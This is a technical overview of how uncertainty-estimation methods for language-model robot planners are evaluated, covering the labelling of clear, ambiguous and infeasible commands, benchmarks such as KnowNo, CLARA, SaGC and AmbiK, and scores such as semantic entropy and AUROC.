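# Evaluating uncertainty methods for language-model robot planners: baselines, environments and metrics

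## Commands a robot should carry out, query or decline

A robot planner is a language model, or a vision-language model (which also takes in images), that turns a person's command and a scene into the robot's next steps. Given "heat my lunch", it might return "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and other software then moves the arm. The model tends to return a plausible next step for almost any command, even one that leaves out something essential or that no robot could carry out in the scene. Researchers therefore add an uncertainty method, which estimates from the model's outputs whether the robot should go ahead. To test such a method, they must first decide what the robot should do with each command.

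Whether a robot should carry out, query or decline a command depends on more than the wording. In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) imagine a person saying "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a place with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. A cooking robot fixed in the kitchen should make coffee. A cleaning robot can't help with tiredness and should decline. A massage robot might be able to help, but it has too little information and should ask for more.

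The three cases have the same wording and surroundings and differ only in the robot. The command is *clear* for the cooking robot, which can act without further information, given the scene and its abilities. It is *ambiguous* for the massage robot, which could carry it out but must first learn which of several readings the person means. It is *infeasible* for the cleaning robot, which cannot carry it out in this scene under any reading. Some tests group ambiguous and infeasible commands together as *unclear*.

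The right response to a command depends on the scene as well as the robot. "Pick up the cup" is clear with one cup on the counter but ambiguous with three, as Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *AmbiK*. Earlier conversation can also resolve ambiguity. If someone has just asked for the ceramic cup, "put the cup on the kitchen table" should be clear. Ivanova and colleagues leave such history out of their dataset so that every method has the same information.

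Clear and ambiguous commands are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because a command can allow several actions without calling for a question. If a person wants a soda and would be happy with either Coke or Sprite, the robot can just bring one. Ivanova and colleagues therefore call an instruction ambiguous only if some step of the plan leaves a choice open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. They object to how Park and colleagues use the word in the CLARA data, where requests like "cook something delicious" count as ambiguous although many dishes would do and the cook need not ask. Common sense is enough to settle some other choices. People expect a robot to wash the vegetables for a salad without asking, and a person who wants them unwashed should say so. The objection seems right for a robot that lives with people, because a question is worth the interruption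 only if the answer could change what the robot should do.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) include some unusual infeasible commands in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*. "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" contradicts itself, and "Turn off the monitor" leaves the robot nothing to do when the monitor is already off. The researchers group these with ambiguous requests under *abstention*, which means withholding execution, by asking or declining, when a command does not fit the scene and the robot's capabilities.

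### From a command to a decision

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the KnowNo method through an example that shows each stage. A person says "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic.

The planner first needs a description of the scene. In text-based tests, this is a list of objects supplied by an object detector or by the experimenters. Other tests give the model the image directly. The prompt then adds the command and usually a few worked examples from other scenes. If the detector misses the plastic bowl, a text-based planner receives no information about it, and the errors that follow have nothing to do with the command.

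In CLARA, the planner outputs a short instruction, such as "pick the yellow block", in a form that the robot's software can execute. KnowNo has the model write several lettered candidate steps, adds a final option for "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter.

The method uses these outputs to compute an *uncertainty score* or a *prediction set*, which it compares with a threshold. An uncertainty score is a number that should be higher when the command is unclear or the plan is likely to be wrong. CLARA's score reflects how much the planner's answers vary when the worked examples in the prompt change. A prediction set contains the candidate actions left after the method removes the improbable ones. Both methods choose the threshold using examples whose answers are already known.

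Under KnowNo, the robot acts if only one option remains in the set. If several remain, such as both bowls, it shows them to a person and asks which one to choose. If the right action is not in the set, the person stops the robot.

CLARA adds a step for commands whose uncertainty score is above the threshold; the robot carries out the rest directly. In this step, CLARA tells the language model what kind of robot it is and what actions it can perform, then asks whether such a robot could do the job. If the model answers "no", CLARA labels the command infeasible. If it answers "yes", CLARA labels the command ambiguous and has the model write a question for the user. After the user replies, the system adds the exchange to the prompt and estimates the uncertainty again, so a vague answer can lead to another question.

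The extra step is needed because a single threshold on a score can only separate commands the robot should carry out from those it should not, and the robot must also choose between asking and declining. That choice requires information about what the robot can do, which CLARA gets from the model and KnowNo largely leaves to the person.

### What a high score can mean

Even "stop" covers several situations, because a plan can be doubtful for at least four reasons that call for different responses.

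A command may lack information the robot needs. In an example from *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a person says "Pick up the apple on the table" when the table holds several apples. Only the person knows which apple they mean, so the robot should ask. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) stress in *Position* that developers cannot solve this problem with more training. Even a model with perfect knowledge of kitchens would have to find out which apple the person has in mind.

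The problem may instead be that the robot cannot carry out the command. A robot with only a camera and a gripper, which Yeke and colleagues assume, cannot answer "Does the orange smell bad?" The scene can also make a command impossible, since a keyboard will not fit inside a cup however good the gripper is. *LBAP* (2024) treats both limits as "action feasibility", meaning whether the robot could complete an action in the scene safely and effectively.

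A milder version of the same problem arises when the robot has a skill but performs it badly. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, consider a robot that must fit a block into a hole. If the person has not said which hole, the robot can find out with a short question. If every motion the robot can generate would miss the hole, asking about the person's wishes will not help, and someone has to correct the movement. Correcting it takes far more effort than answering a question, which is a good reason for a method to distinguish the two cases.

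Sun and colleagues say that a robot told to "pick up the toy car from under the table" should move and look if it cannot see the car from where it stands. Park and colleagues admit that their system, CLARA, handles such cases poorly, because it treats an object it has not yet seen as a sign that the command is ambiguous and asks the user. In one of their demonstrations in a simulated household, the robot is told to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and it searches countertops, shelves and cabinets until it finds the saltshaker. In another, it is told to put "something" in the drawer. It rightly asks what, and the user answers that it should be the saltshaker. Very early in the search, the uncertainty score rises again and the robot asks where the saltshaker is. This second question was much less justified, since the robot could have kept opening cabinets.

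Finally, the model may lack relevant knowledge. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) describes a robot that has to bake bread and picks a plastic tray, because the language model did not take into account that the tray could melt in the oven. The request was reasonable and the kitchen has suitable cookware, so the error comes from the model. Such errors are hard for any uncertainty method to detect, because missing knowledge does not necessarily raise the uncertainty score. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models tend to be overconfident when they should be uncertain, and a model that overlooks melting may well rank the plastic tray first.

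Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the events themselves, like the fall of a coin, and no amount of data removes it. The plastic tray is a fair example of epistemic uncertainty, but the apples fit neither kind well. The doubt about which apple is meant is irreducible from the command alone, yet one question would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore argue that the division loses its meaning for systems that can talk to their users.

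Robotics papers also differ in how they use these terms. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) classifies the clarity of the command as epistemic uncertainty, along with the model's familiarity with the task. It uses a separate "intrinsic" component for the chance that the plan fails when the robot carries it out. Asking what would remove the doubt (an answer, a look around, a better model) is usually safer than relying on a paper's label.

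Several of these researchers consider a single uncertainty score too coarse. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, observes that a confidence score can be low because the action is hard, which calls for caution, or because the request is ambiguous, which calls for a question. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about the accept-or-reject scores that some robots use to vet their own motions. Park and colleagues, whose system uses one score and a feasibility check, name finer types of uncertainty as future work. A real command can also combine sources of uncertainty. "Deliver this glass to another room" does not specify which room, and on the way the robot may meet people and obstacles it could not have foreseen.

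### What an evaluation can check

Researchers can test an uncertainty method by comparing its behaviour with the command's label, the alternatives the robot should have offered, or the task's outcome. These three checks can give different results for the same robot on the same command.

The simplest evaluation compares a method's output with labels. Annotators label each command in the test set as clear, ambiguous or infeasible, and researchers check whether the uncertainty scores are higher for the unclear commands, or whether the robot's decision matches the label. This requires only text, not a robot arm. But a method gets full credit for stopping at an ambiguous command, regardless of what it says next.

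Liang and colleagues show that the usual definition of success is too generous, because it requires only that the robot's prediction set include what the person wanted. In their example, a person asks for the soda, and the set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple. The robot correctly stops to ask, and the method counts as successful because the set includes the drink the person wanted. But the robot asks the wrong question, since an apple is not a soda. Catching this error requires comparing the robot's options with a list of the real alternatives. A question can also leave something out. CLARA failed on the command "give someone something to drink", which specifies neither the person nor the drink, because it asked only about the person.

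Many evaluations do not grade the clarifying questions a planner asks. Ivanova and colleagues, for example, supply a clarifying question and its answer with each pair of tasks, but they do not grade questions from the methods they test, because those methods typically have no specific way to generate them.

The remaining check is the task outcome, which is presumably what the robot's owner cares about most. Yin and colleagues judge an uncertainty score by whether it is low for plans that usually succeed and high for plans that usually fail. This check can completely contradict the label. Suppose a person asks for the wine glass at the back of a crowded shelf, and there is only one, so the command is clear. If the gripper knocks such glasses over more than half the time, a high score is a false alarm according to the label but a correct warning according to the outcome. Now suppose there are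 two cups, the person says "pick up the cup", and the robot takes one without asking. If it happens to take the right one, the outcome is fine, but the label check records a mistake. Matsnev records the two separately, marking whether each task's request was underspecified and whether each attempt succeeded.

Asking a good question does not ensure that the robot completes the task either. KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete a chosen share of its tasks, but Ren and colleagues state that this guarantee assumes the text fully describes the objects, the person helps faithfully, and the robot can execute the step it selects. A robot may ask about the right two bowls, be told to use the plastic one, and still drop it on the way to the microwave.

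Outcomes are hardest to interpret when a command is infeasible, because the task remains undone whether the robot declines or tries and fails. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, call trying and failing "Failed Persistence". They study it in vision-language-action models, single networks that map images and an instruction directly to robot motion and often have no standard way to decline a command. To distinguish the two behaviours, they run each impossible command alongside a valid version of the same task from the same starting position. They then compare the movements, checking whether the arm still heads for the original object, how closely it follows the path it took when the task was possible, and whether its motions become smaller. These comparisons measure only what the robot did, and the researchers make no claim about whether the network recognised that anything was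 wrong with the command.

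## Test environments and how their commands are labelled

The text and tabletop tests in the table come from four research groups. Ren and colleagues built four settings for KnowNo. Park and colleagues built two robot tests for CLARA and a text dataset called SaGC (Situational Awareness for Goal Classification in Robotic Tasks). Liang and colleagues extended one KnowNo setting into Safe Mobile Manipulation. Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK. Calibration scenarios are the labelled examples a method uses to set its threshold.

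| Environment | What the planner receives | Size | Types of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo tabletop | Object list from a simulator | 400 calibration scenarios; 200 trials per method in each of three settings | Clear, ambiguous |
| KnowNo food sorting | Object list from a real robot's camera | 28 toy items, three per scene; 50 robot trials per method | Mostly ambiguous |
| KnowNo kitchen | Object list for a real mobile robot | 300 tasks, three objects per scene | Clear, ambiguous |
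| KnowNo two-arm | Object list from a real robot's camera | 10 robot trials | Ambiguous |
| SaGC | Lists of objects, rooms and people; type of robot | 5,222 commands | Clear, ambiguous, infeasible |
| CLARA tabletop | Object list from a simulator | 108 clear and 60 ambiguous cases | Clear, ambiguous |
| CLARA handover | Object list from a real robot's camera | 18 cases, six of each type | Clear, ambiguous, infeasible |
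| Safe Mobile Manipulation | Object list | 400 calibration, 200 test and 200 safety-critical scenarios | Clear, ambiguous, some dangerous |
| AmbiK | Object list, about 23 objects on average | 2,000 tasks in 1,000 pairs | Clear, ambiguous |

In all nine, the planner takes text as input, even where the robot has a camera. Two newer benchmarks go beyond text. RoboAbstention uses images of real scenes, and ConflictVLA-Bench examines how a robot moves.

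The last column applies one set of definitions to all the datasets, although their builders used different definitions. Some builders started from a hidden goal and made the wording vague, some started from a label and had a language model write a command to fit it, and some started from a clear task and removed a detail. The starting point strongly affects what "ambiguous" means in each test.

### Vague wording over a hidden goal

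Ren and colleagues build each KnowNo scenario from an environment, a goal and an instruction. The goal is what the simulated person wants, and the planner sees only the instruction. In the tabletop simulation, a template produces an exact goal, such as putting two blocks to the left of the green bowl. The researchers then replace part of it with vaguer words. In the *attribute* setting, a bowl becomes a "receptacle" and blue becomes "navy". In the *numeric* setting, two or three blocks become "a few". In the *spatial* setting, a direction becomes "next to", which could mean any of four sides, or "lateral to", which could mean left or right.

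Most of the attribute changes leave the command clear, because a planner that can recognise navy as a shade of blue doesn't need to ask for clarification. However, "the blue object" is ambiguous when the table has both a blue block and a blue bowl. The spatial changes do create ambiguity, but only because the original template specified a side. Someone who says "put the yellow block next to the green bowl" would usually accept any side. The simulated person accepts only the original one, so a robot that picks one of the four sides without asking will be wrong about three times in four.

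The food-sorting test also leaves some of the person's preferences unstated. The robot must put food the person likes on one plate and food they dislike on another, but the prompt gives only ten of the preferences, such as a liking for corn and a dislike of pretzels. A planner could reasonably guess that someone who likes corn and celery also likes carrots, which is correct in this test. The command's ambiguity therefore depends partly on how well the planner guesses. Ren and colleagues also kept some similar-looking items, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, out of the same scene because the object detector confused them. This keeps detection errors from being mistaken for uncertainty about the person's wishes, but it also makes the scenes easier than those on a real table.

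Every instruction in the two-arm setting is ambiguous because each arm can reach only part of the table, and a person may ask for a mango without saying which side they are standing on.

The kitchen setting is more varied, with seven types of instruction. "Bring me a Coke" is clear, and a request for a healthy fruit to munch on takes only a little thought to match to the apple. Either Coke or Pepsi satisfies "Bring me a cola", and either Red Bull or jalapeño chips would do for "something with a kick". "Put the Coke in the drawer" doesn't specify which drawer. Some instructions depend on safety, like the one about the bowl and the microwave. The last type is Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In one, the objects are a sponge and a bag of rice chips, and the person says they no longer want to use "it" for cleaning and asks the robot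 to throw it away.

Ren and colleagues count the Winograd instructions as ambiguous, but a careful listener knows that "it" is the sponge. If a robot has to ask, the problem is its language model. KnowNo's labels don't distinguish this from a command that lacks information only the person can supply. They record the right next step, or several acceptable ones, but not whether the robot should have asked. Ivanova and colleagues count 170 of the 300 kitchen tasks as ambiguous and consider the division into types inconsistent.

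Liang and colleagues use the same types of kitchen instruction but record every option that fits the request, so they can check the whole set of options a robot offers. They also separate "Bring me that soda", where the person wants a particular drink, from "Bring me a cola", where any cola will do. They then add ovens, fryers, trays, electronics and clothing so that more can go wrong. "Place the tray in the oven" has one safe answer if one tray is metal and the other plastic. "Please bake some cookies for me" has two safe answers if there is also a glass tray. "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" has no safe answer.

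The robot can physically put the metal bowl in the microwave, so the command isn't infeasible in the strict sense. Liang and colleagues want the robot to put safety first and ask for clarification whenever there is a potential hazard. Their scheme has no separate response for refusing a command.

### Commands written to fit a label

Park and colleagues chose each command's label before the command was written. They described 15 scenes and three robots, one each for cooking, cleaning and massage, and wrote 105 clear commands by hand. (They describe writing three for each scene and robot, which would make 135.) They then gave GPT-3.5 a scene, the robot's possible actions and a few of the examples, and asked it to write either a clear command like the examples, a creative one that lacked information but was still possible, or a simple one that only this robot could not do. They also added commands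 that were only partly feasible, such as "bake buns and repair the desk".

Four validators checked the commands. They could accept, relabel or discard each one, and they changed about 10% of the labels. Under their guidelines, a command was ambiguous if several answers could apply or if it contained a word like "or" or "any". It was infeasible if it had nothing to do with the robot's type or, apparently, if it required an object missing from the scene. The validators discarded commands they could not decide about, which makes the labels more dependable but removes borderline cases that are probably common in a home.

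SaGC contains 1,749 clear, 1,560 ambiguous and 1,917 infeasible commands, which add up to 5,226. Park and colleagues give a total of 5,222 in the main text, and their appendix gives 5,226 as the number GPT-3.5 generated before the validators discarded any. The difference of four is too small to affect a result. The CLARA tabletop test has a larger discrepancy, since its 108 clear and 60 ambiguous cases add up to 168 but the stated total is 188.

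Ivanova and colleagues give a very different size for SaGC, 1,639 tasks with 636 of them ambiguous, and don't explain the figure. Their table row is labelled "household tasks", so they may have counted only part of the dataset. If so, it wasn't a random part, because 39% of their tasks are ambiguous, compared with 30% in the counts from Park and colleagues. They may instead have used a different release. Until someone settles this, researchers who report a result on "SaGC" should state how many commands they used.

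### Clear tasks with a detail removed

For AmbiK, Ivanova and colleagues listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items and grouped similar ones, such as different types of yogurt. Each scene includes at least three items from each of several groups, so a vague word could usually refer to more than one item. Mistral, a language model, wrote a clear task for each of 1,000 scenes. ChatGPT then wrote vaguer versions of each task, and annotators chose one and corrected it where necessary. For example, a task that ends with pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" might be changed to say only "a mug".

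The ambiguous tasks fall into three groups by the knowledge needed to resolve them. The mug task depends on *preferences*, which only the person knows, so the robot should always ask. Other tasks need only *common sense*. If a person wants two eggs cracked into a blender and there are both chicken and goose eggs, the robot should use the chicken eggs. The rest concern *safety*. For example, the robot should heat water for tea in the kettle instead of the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues want the robot to ask few questions about common sense or safety, although they consider an obvious question more forgivable when it concerns safety.

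Annotators decided which group a task belongs to by imagining a stranger giving them the instruction and considering whether they would need to ask. Three team members did this and agreed more than 95% of the time. Good safety tasks were hard to collect, so the guidelines were to choose the safety version if it was adequate, then the common-sense version, and to use preferences last. In the finished dataset, preferences account for 42% of the pairs, common sense for 42.5% and safety for 15.5%.

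AmbiK labels 1,000 tasks as ambiguous, but only about 420 of them, or 21% of the whole dataset, call for a question. The difference comes from the annotation guidelines, under which a task is ambiguous if it would raise questions from a human, or if it might not be obvious to a robot that lacks ordinary human knowledge. By the definition generally used for robot planners, the second kind of task is clear, and a robot that asks about it is asking unnecessarily.

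### One command under four schemes

The command "place the bowl in the microwave", given with one metal and one plastic bowl on the counter, gets different labels under different schemes. Ren and colleagues introduce it as a case in which the robot should ask, but under their measure of success the robot does equally well if it chooses the plastic bowl without asking. Liang and colleagues consider the command unambiguous because only one bowl is safe, so a question counts against the robot. AmbiK's guidelines also favour acting without a question, since knowledge of safety is enough to identify the right bowl. Under SaGC's guidelines, the command is probably ambiguous for a robot that can heat food, because either bowl fits the words. For a massage robot, it is infeasible.

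When a ceramic bowl is added, there are two safe bowls, and Liang and colleagues want the robot to ask which one to use. Ivanova and colleagues have a similar case, in which a task doesn't specify which plate to use for buffalo wings. They classify it under safety and accept any microwave-safe plate, so the robot should normally just choose one. Choosing seems better for a home robot, unless the person cares which bowl they eat from, which the command doesn't indicate.

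The dispute over whether "cook something delicious" is ambiguous arises from the same uncertainty. Park and colleagues list a version of this command among CLARA's failures because the planner heated some bacon and bread without asking anything. By AmbiK's standard, the robot may have acted correctly. But bacon is a poor guess when the robot doesn't know the person's diet, and AmbiK's definition does take account of wrong choices with undesirable consequences.

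Park and colleagues don't apply their rule evenly either. One of the clear examples they wrote for the cooking robot is "I just worked out help me", in a kitchen with coffee, water, bread, buns, bacon, a banana and an apple. That request is at least as open as one for something delicious. In their tabletop test, "put all blocks on different corners" counts as clear, although it doesn't specify which block goes where. An automatic grader judged a question about the red block's corner to be informative, yet any question about a clear command counts as a mistake in the test.

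AmbiK is open to a similar objection. One task tells the robot to fill "the food storage container" with honey when there is a glass one and a plastic one. Ivanova and colleagues treat this as a preference, so the robot must ask, but many people would be happy with either. The person in the dataset wants the glass container because the original, clear version of the task mentioned glass, just as the simulated person in KnowNo's spatial setting cares about the side because the template chose one. In both cases, researchers generated the command in a way that created a preference a real speaker might not have.

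In some datasets, the robot should resolve uncertainty without asking for help. Ivanova and colleagues describe one called Situated Instruction Following, in which the instruction leaves several places to search for an object. The robot should work out where to look from the surroundings and the person's location.

These differences can change how methods rank. A planner that asks whenever several objects fit the command would match SaGC's guidelines well, but it would ask unnecessarily about many of AmbiK's common-sense tasks. Giving it better common sense could improve its results on AmbiK and worsen them on SaGC.

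### What the construction does to a test

When a language model writes commands to fit a label, it may leave clues to the label in the wording. Park and colleagues provide some evidence of this by training BERT, a small language model, to predict SaGC's labels. After training on 1,000 examples, BERT labelled 92.6% of the remaining commands correctly. When they trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 33.3% on average, about what guessing among three labels would give. Clues in the wording could explain this drop, but so could the lack of training examples for the new robot, since a clear command for a cooking robot is often infeasible for a cleaning robot. Either way, the results show that a model can score very well on SaGC without a general understanding of what robots can do.

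The dataset may also favour GPT-3.5, which wrote its commands. Park and colleagues think this effect is small because GPT-3.5 did not get the best results on them. That is reasonable evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't rule out clues that any model could pick up. The validators also knew the research question, and they reviewed existing labels instead of assigning their own.

Some of these clues are less useful in AmbiK, because both versions of a task share a scene and most of their words. A method can't do well just by recognising that certain foods or appliances tend to appear in ambiguous tasks. But removing a detail to make a command ambiguous also shortens it. Ambiguous tasks average 21.2 words and clear ones 26.2, so an uncertainty score that varies with length could separate the two without detecting ambiguity.

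The object lists simplify the tests in other ways. With three objects on a kitchen counter, KnowNo's handful of candidate steps can cover most of the sensible choices. AmbiK's longer lists contain more alternatives, and its plans average 7.4 actions, so the planner must also notice the gap at the right point in a longer task. Both kinds of list give the planner information that a robot would have to get by sight, such as whether a bowl is metal or plastic. AmbiK's lists also leave out how objects are arranged, as Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge. If a person asked for "the mug by the sink", a planner with only a list of mugs could not tell which one they meant, though anyone in the room could.

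KnowNo and AmbiK contain no commands that the robot should decline as infeasible. In KnowNo, there is always a correct action, and if none of the listed steps is right, the person can supply one when the robot asks. Following AmbiK's guidelines, annotators eliminated many infeasible commands before testing. If a task mentioned an object missing from the scene, they added the object to the list, and if a task was completely strange, such as a recipe for mixing wine and mayonnaise, they deleted it. A method could therefore do well on either test and still send a robot to look for a mug that doesn't exist, or respond to every problem with a question, even when declining would be better.

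SaGC includes infeasible commands, but many of them ask for something unrelated to the robot's job, such as asking a massage robot for a glass of water. A planner can often spot such a mismatch from the topic alone. CLARA can fail when the topic is misleading. It treated "Clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana" as feasible for the cooking robot, an error Park and colleagues attribute to the familiar cooking words. Some labels are also debatable. "Organize the desk" counts as infeasible for a cleaning robot that can only clean and wipe, though wiping the desk might satisfy a person. The handover test has clearer limits, since the robot can only pick things up and give them to people. Its infeasible commands, such as wiping the desk or smashing an object, fall outside those actions, but there are only six such cases.

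## Uncertainty scores and how well they separate clear from unclear commands

Park and colleagues compared five uncertainty scores on labelled commands: predictive entropy, length-normalised entropy, semantic entropy, lexical similarity and the score they designed for CLARA. All five measure how much the planner's output could have varied, rather than any property of the command itself. They can therefore separate clear from unclear commands only if the planner's output is more variable when the command is unclear.

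### Entropy over tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely. Park and colleagues compute *predictive entropy* by adding the entropies at all positions in the output:

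H = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(token v at position t) log p(token v at position t)

Here v runs over the vocabulary and t over the T positions in the output.

Suppose a planner is given the command "pick a block" on a table with a red, a yellow and a blue block, and it writes "robot.pick(yellow block)" in eight tokens. Each colour has a probability of one third, and every other token is certain. Only the colour contributes to the entropy, which is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms.

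Because the score is a sum, it grows with the length of the output. A clear command that needs an 80-token plan, with an entropy of 0.02 at each token, scores 1.6 and so looks less clear than the ambiguous "pick a block". *Length-normalised entropy* corrects this case by dividing the sum by the output length T, which gives 0.14 for the ambiguous command and 0.02 for the clear one.

Dividing by the number of tokens causes the opposite mistake when the doubt concerns one word in a long plan. If the uncertain colour appears in an otherwise certain 80-token plan, the average entropy falls to 0.014 per token. A short, clear command with an entropy of 0.02 per token would score as more uncertain, although plain entropy would rank the two correctly. This is a realistic problem for robots because plans often contain several actions, and the missing detail may affect only one.

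Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, explain that dividing by length means assuming that longer outputs are no more uncertain than shorter ones. In their question-answering tests, dividing by length made a large difference on a dataset with both short and long answers, and none on a dataset where nearly all answers were a few words long. They define predictive entropy slightly differently, as the entropy over whole answers, and estimate it from several samples. Park and colleagues' sum over the tokens of a single output is a noisier estimate of the same quantity.

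Another score is the highest token entropy in the output. In the example, this is 1.10, from the doubtful colour, however long the plan is. *SAFE* (2025) includes both the average and the maximum among its baselines for detecting failures in vision-language-action models. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) also objects to treating all token entropies alike in such models, and proposes combining them in ways that reflect the arm's timing and motion. But a choice between "block" and "cube" can raise the maximum even if the robot would do the same thing either way.

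These scores have several names. *ReDAct* (2026), for example, calls length-normalised entropy "mean token entropy" and applies it to agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation.

To compute these entropy scores, a developer needs the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. Park and colleagues could not compute either entropy for GPT-3.5, and the problem persists with newer models. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a reasoning step. Only one of the six configurations, Gemma 4 without reasoning, returned usable token probabilities.

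### Comparing whole answers

Entropy over tokens treats two wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome", although the total probability of Paris would then be 0.5 instead of 0.9.

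*Semantic entropy* adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before it computes the entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the distinct meanings c. In the example, the two meanings have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33.

To find the meanings, Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers and compare them in pairs with a small language model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. They checked this step against 300 answers they labelled by hand, and the small model was right for 92.7% of them on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

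*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that if the small model labels two equivalent answers as different, it splits one meaning into two and the entropy score rises. According to the same review, its semantic entropy baseline takes ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, plus the comparisons.

Because a model can produce endless possible answers, in practice Kuhn and colleagues average −log p(c) over the distinct meanings in the sample. Read literally, this formula counts a rare meaning as heavily as a common one, and in the Paris example it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Park and colleagues copy this version but omit the minus sign, which would make the score fall as uncertainty rises. Their results make sense only with the sign restored, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

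Semantic entropy normally requires token probabilities, but researchers can estimate the probability of each meaning from its share of the samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests several count-based versions with ten samples and compares them with a reference version that uses token probabilities and 100 samples.

*Lexical similarity* is simpler. It compares every pair of sampled answers by their words and takes the average:

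LS = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of the n answers. Kuhn and colleagues measure similarity with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. High similarity means low uncertainty, so Park and colleagues write the formula with a distance instead.

The score needs only text, but word overlap poorly predicts what a robot will do. "Pick the red block" and "pick the blue block" share three of their four words but send the arm to different places. "Pick up the mug" and "grab the cup" share only "the" but may well describe the same action.

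Any score based on sampling also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how freely the model departs from its most probable output. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results for semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy at a temperature of 0.5. Earlier work had used 1.0, which they believe would have made the entropy baseline significantly weaker. A new method can therefore look better than it is if the methods it is compared with use an unsuitable temperature.

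### CLARA's context sampling

Park and colleagues wanted a score that works without token probabilities, but doubted that repeating the same prompt would produce varied enough answers. Language models are sensitive to the order of information in a prompt and tend to favour what comes last, so a planner might keep choosing the same block even when the person could have meant any of several.

CLARA therefore samples an action from the planner 15 times, each time selecting some of the worked examples at random and shuffling the list of objects in the scene. The planner should choose the same action for a clear command whichever examples are in the prompt, but changing the examples may be enough to change its choice if the command is unclear. Park and colleagues call this *context sampling*. They also put the words "considering the ambiguity of the goal" before the command to make the model take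 possible uncertainty into account.

CLARA then measures how much the answers differ. It removes the fixed part of each instruction, such as "robot.pick", and keeps the keywords, such as "yellow block". It converts each keyword into a vector with word2vec, a method that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. The score is the mean distance between the vectors over all pairs of samples. When an instruction has several keywords, such as an object and the person who should receive it, CLARA computes this mean for each and averages the results.

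Park and colleagues work through an example with the command "pick a block" and three samples instead of 15. The planner chooses the yellow block, then the red one, then the blue one. The distance is 2.5 between yellow and red, 1.7 between yellow and blue, and 2.3 between red and blue. The average is about 2.2, though they report 2.1. Their printed formula has a different normalising constant and would give 78, so they evidently computed the mean pairwise distance instead.

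Removing the fixed words solves one of the problems with lexical similarity, but the distances still reflect how people use words, not how serious a mistake would be. In the example, a planner whose answers vary between yellow and red gets a higher score than one whose answers vary equally between yellow and blue, although the person is just as likely to get the wrong block. The vectors for a metal bowl and a plastic bowl may also be close together, although confusing the bowls in front of a microwave is much worse than confusing two blocks.

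CLARA can also miss an ambiguity if the planner tends to give the same answer. When a person asked the cooking robot for something delicious, the planner's choice of bacon scored 0.59 and its choice of bread 0.82, both well below the threshold of 1.24. Heating them scored zero. It is debatable whether the robot should have asked, but the low scores show only that the planner made similar choices each time, so the person may still have wanted something else.

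CLARA's scores can fall close to the threshold even when it classifies a command correctly. In its household demonstrations, with a threshold of 1.5, the first step scored 1.21 for the clear command about the saltshaker and 1.55 for the ambiguous command to put "something" in the drawer. An infeasible command to do the laundry scored 1.54. The ambiguous and infeasible commands scored almost the same, which illustrates why CLARA needs a separate feasibility check.

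This sampling takes time. At 15 samples per action, the 13-action search for the saltshaker would require 195 calls to the model. Matsnev considers this kind of overhead unacceptable for most interactive agents and therefore tests only methods in which the model's normal output includes its uncertainty.

### Measuring separation by counting pairs

Park and colleagues compare the scores by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every clear command is paired with every unclear one, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the unclear command has the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

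Suppose two clear commands score 0.2 and 0.9, and three unclear ones score 0.5, 1.1 and 1.4. There are six ways to pair a clear command with an unclear one, and the unclear command scores higher in all of them except the pair with 0.9 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that ranked commands at random would get about 0.5, and one that always ranked unclear commands above clear ones would get 1.

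AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every CLARA score by the same positive constant would leave that order unchanged, so the error in the printed formula does not affect the results. A missing minus sign in the semantic entropy formula would reverse the order and turn an AUROC of 0.86 into 0.14.

AUROC also requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores on different scales. But a robot does need one, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that the chosen threshold will work well. CLARA sets its threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for a set of clear commands, so the robot will treat about one in five similar clear commands as unclear.

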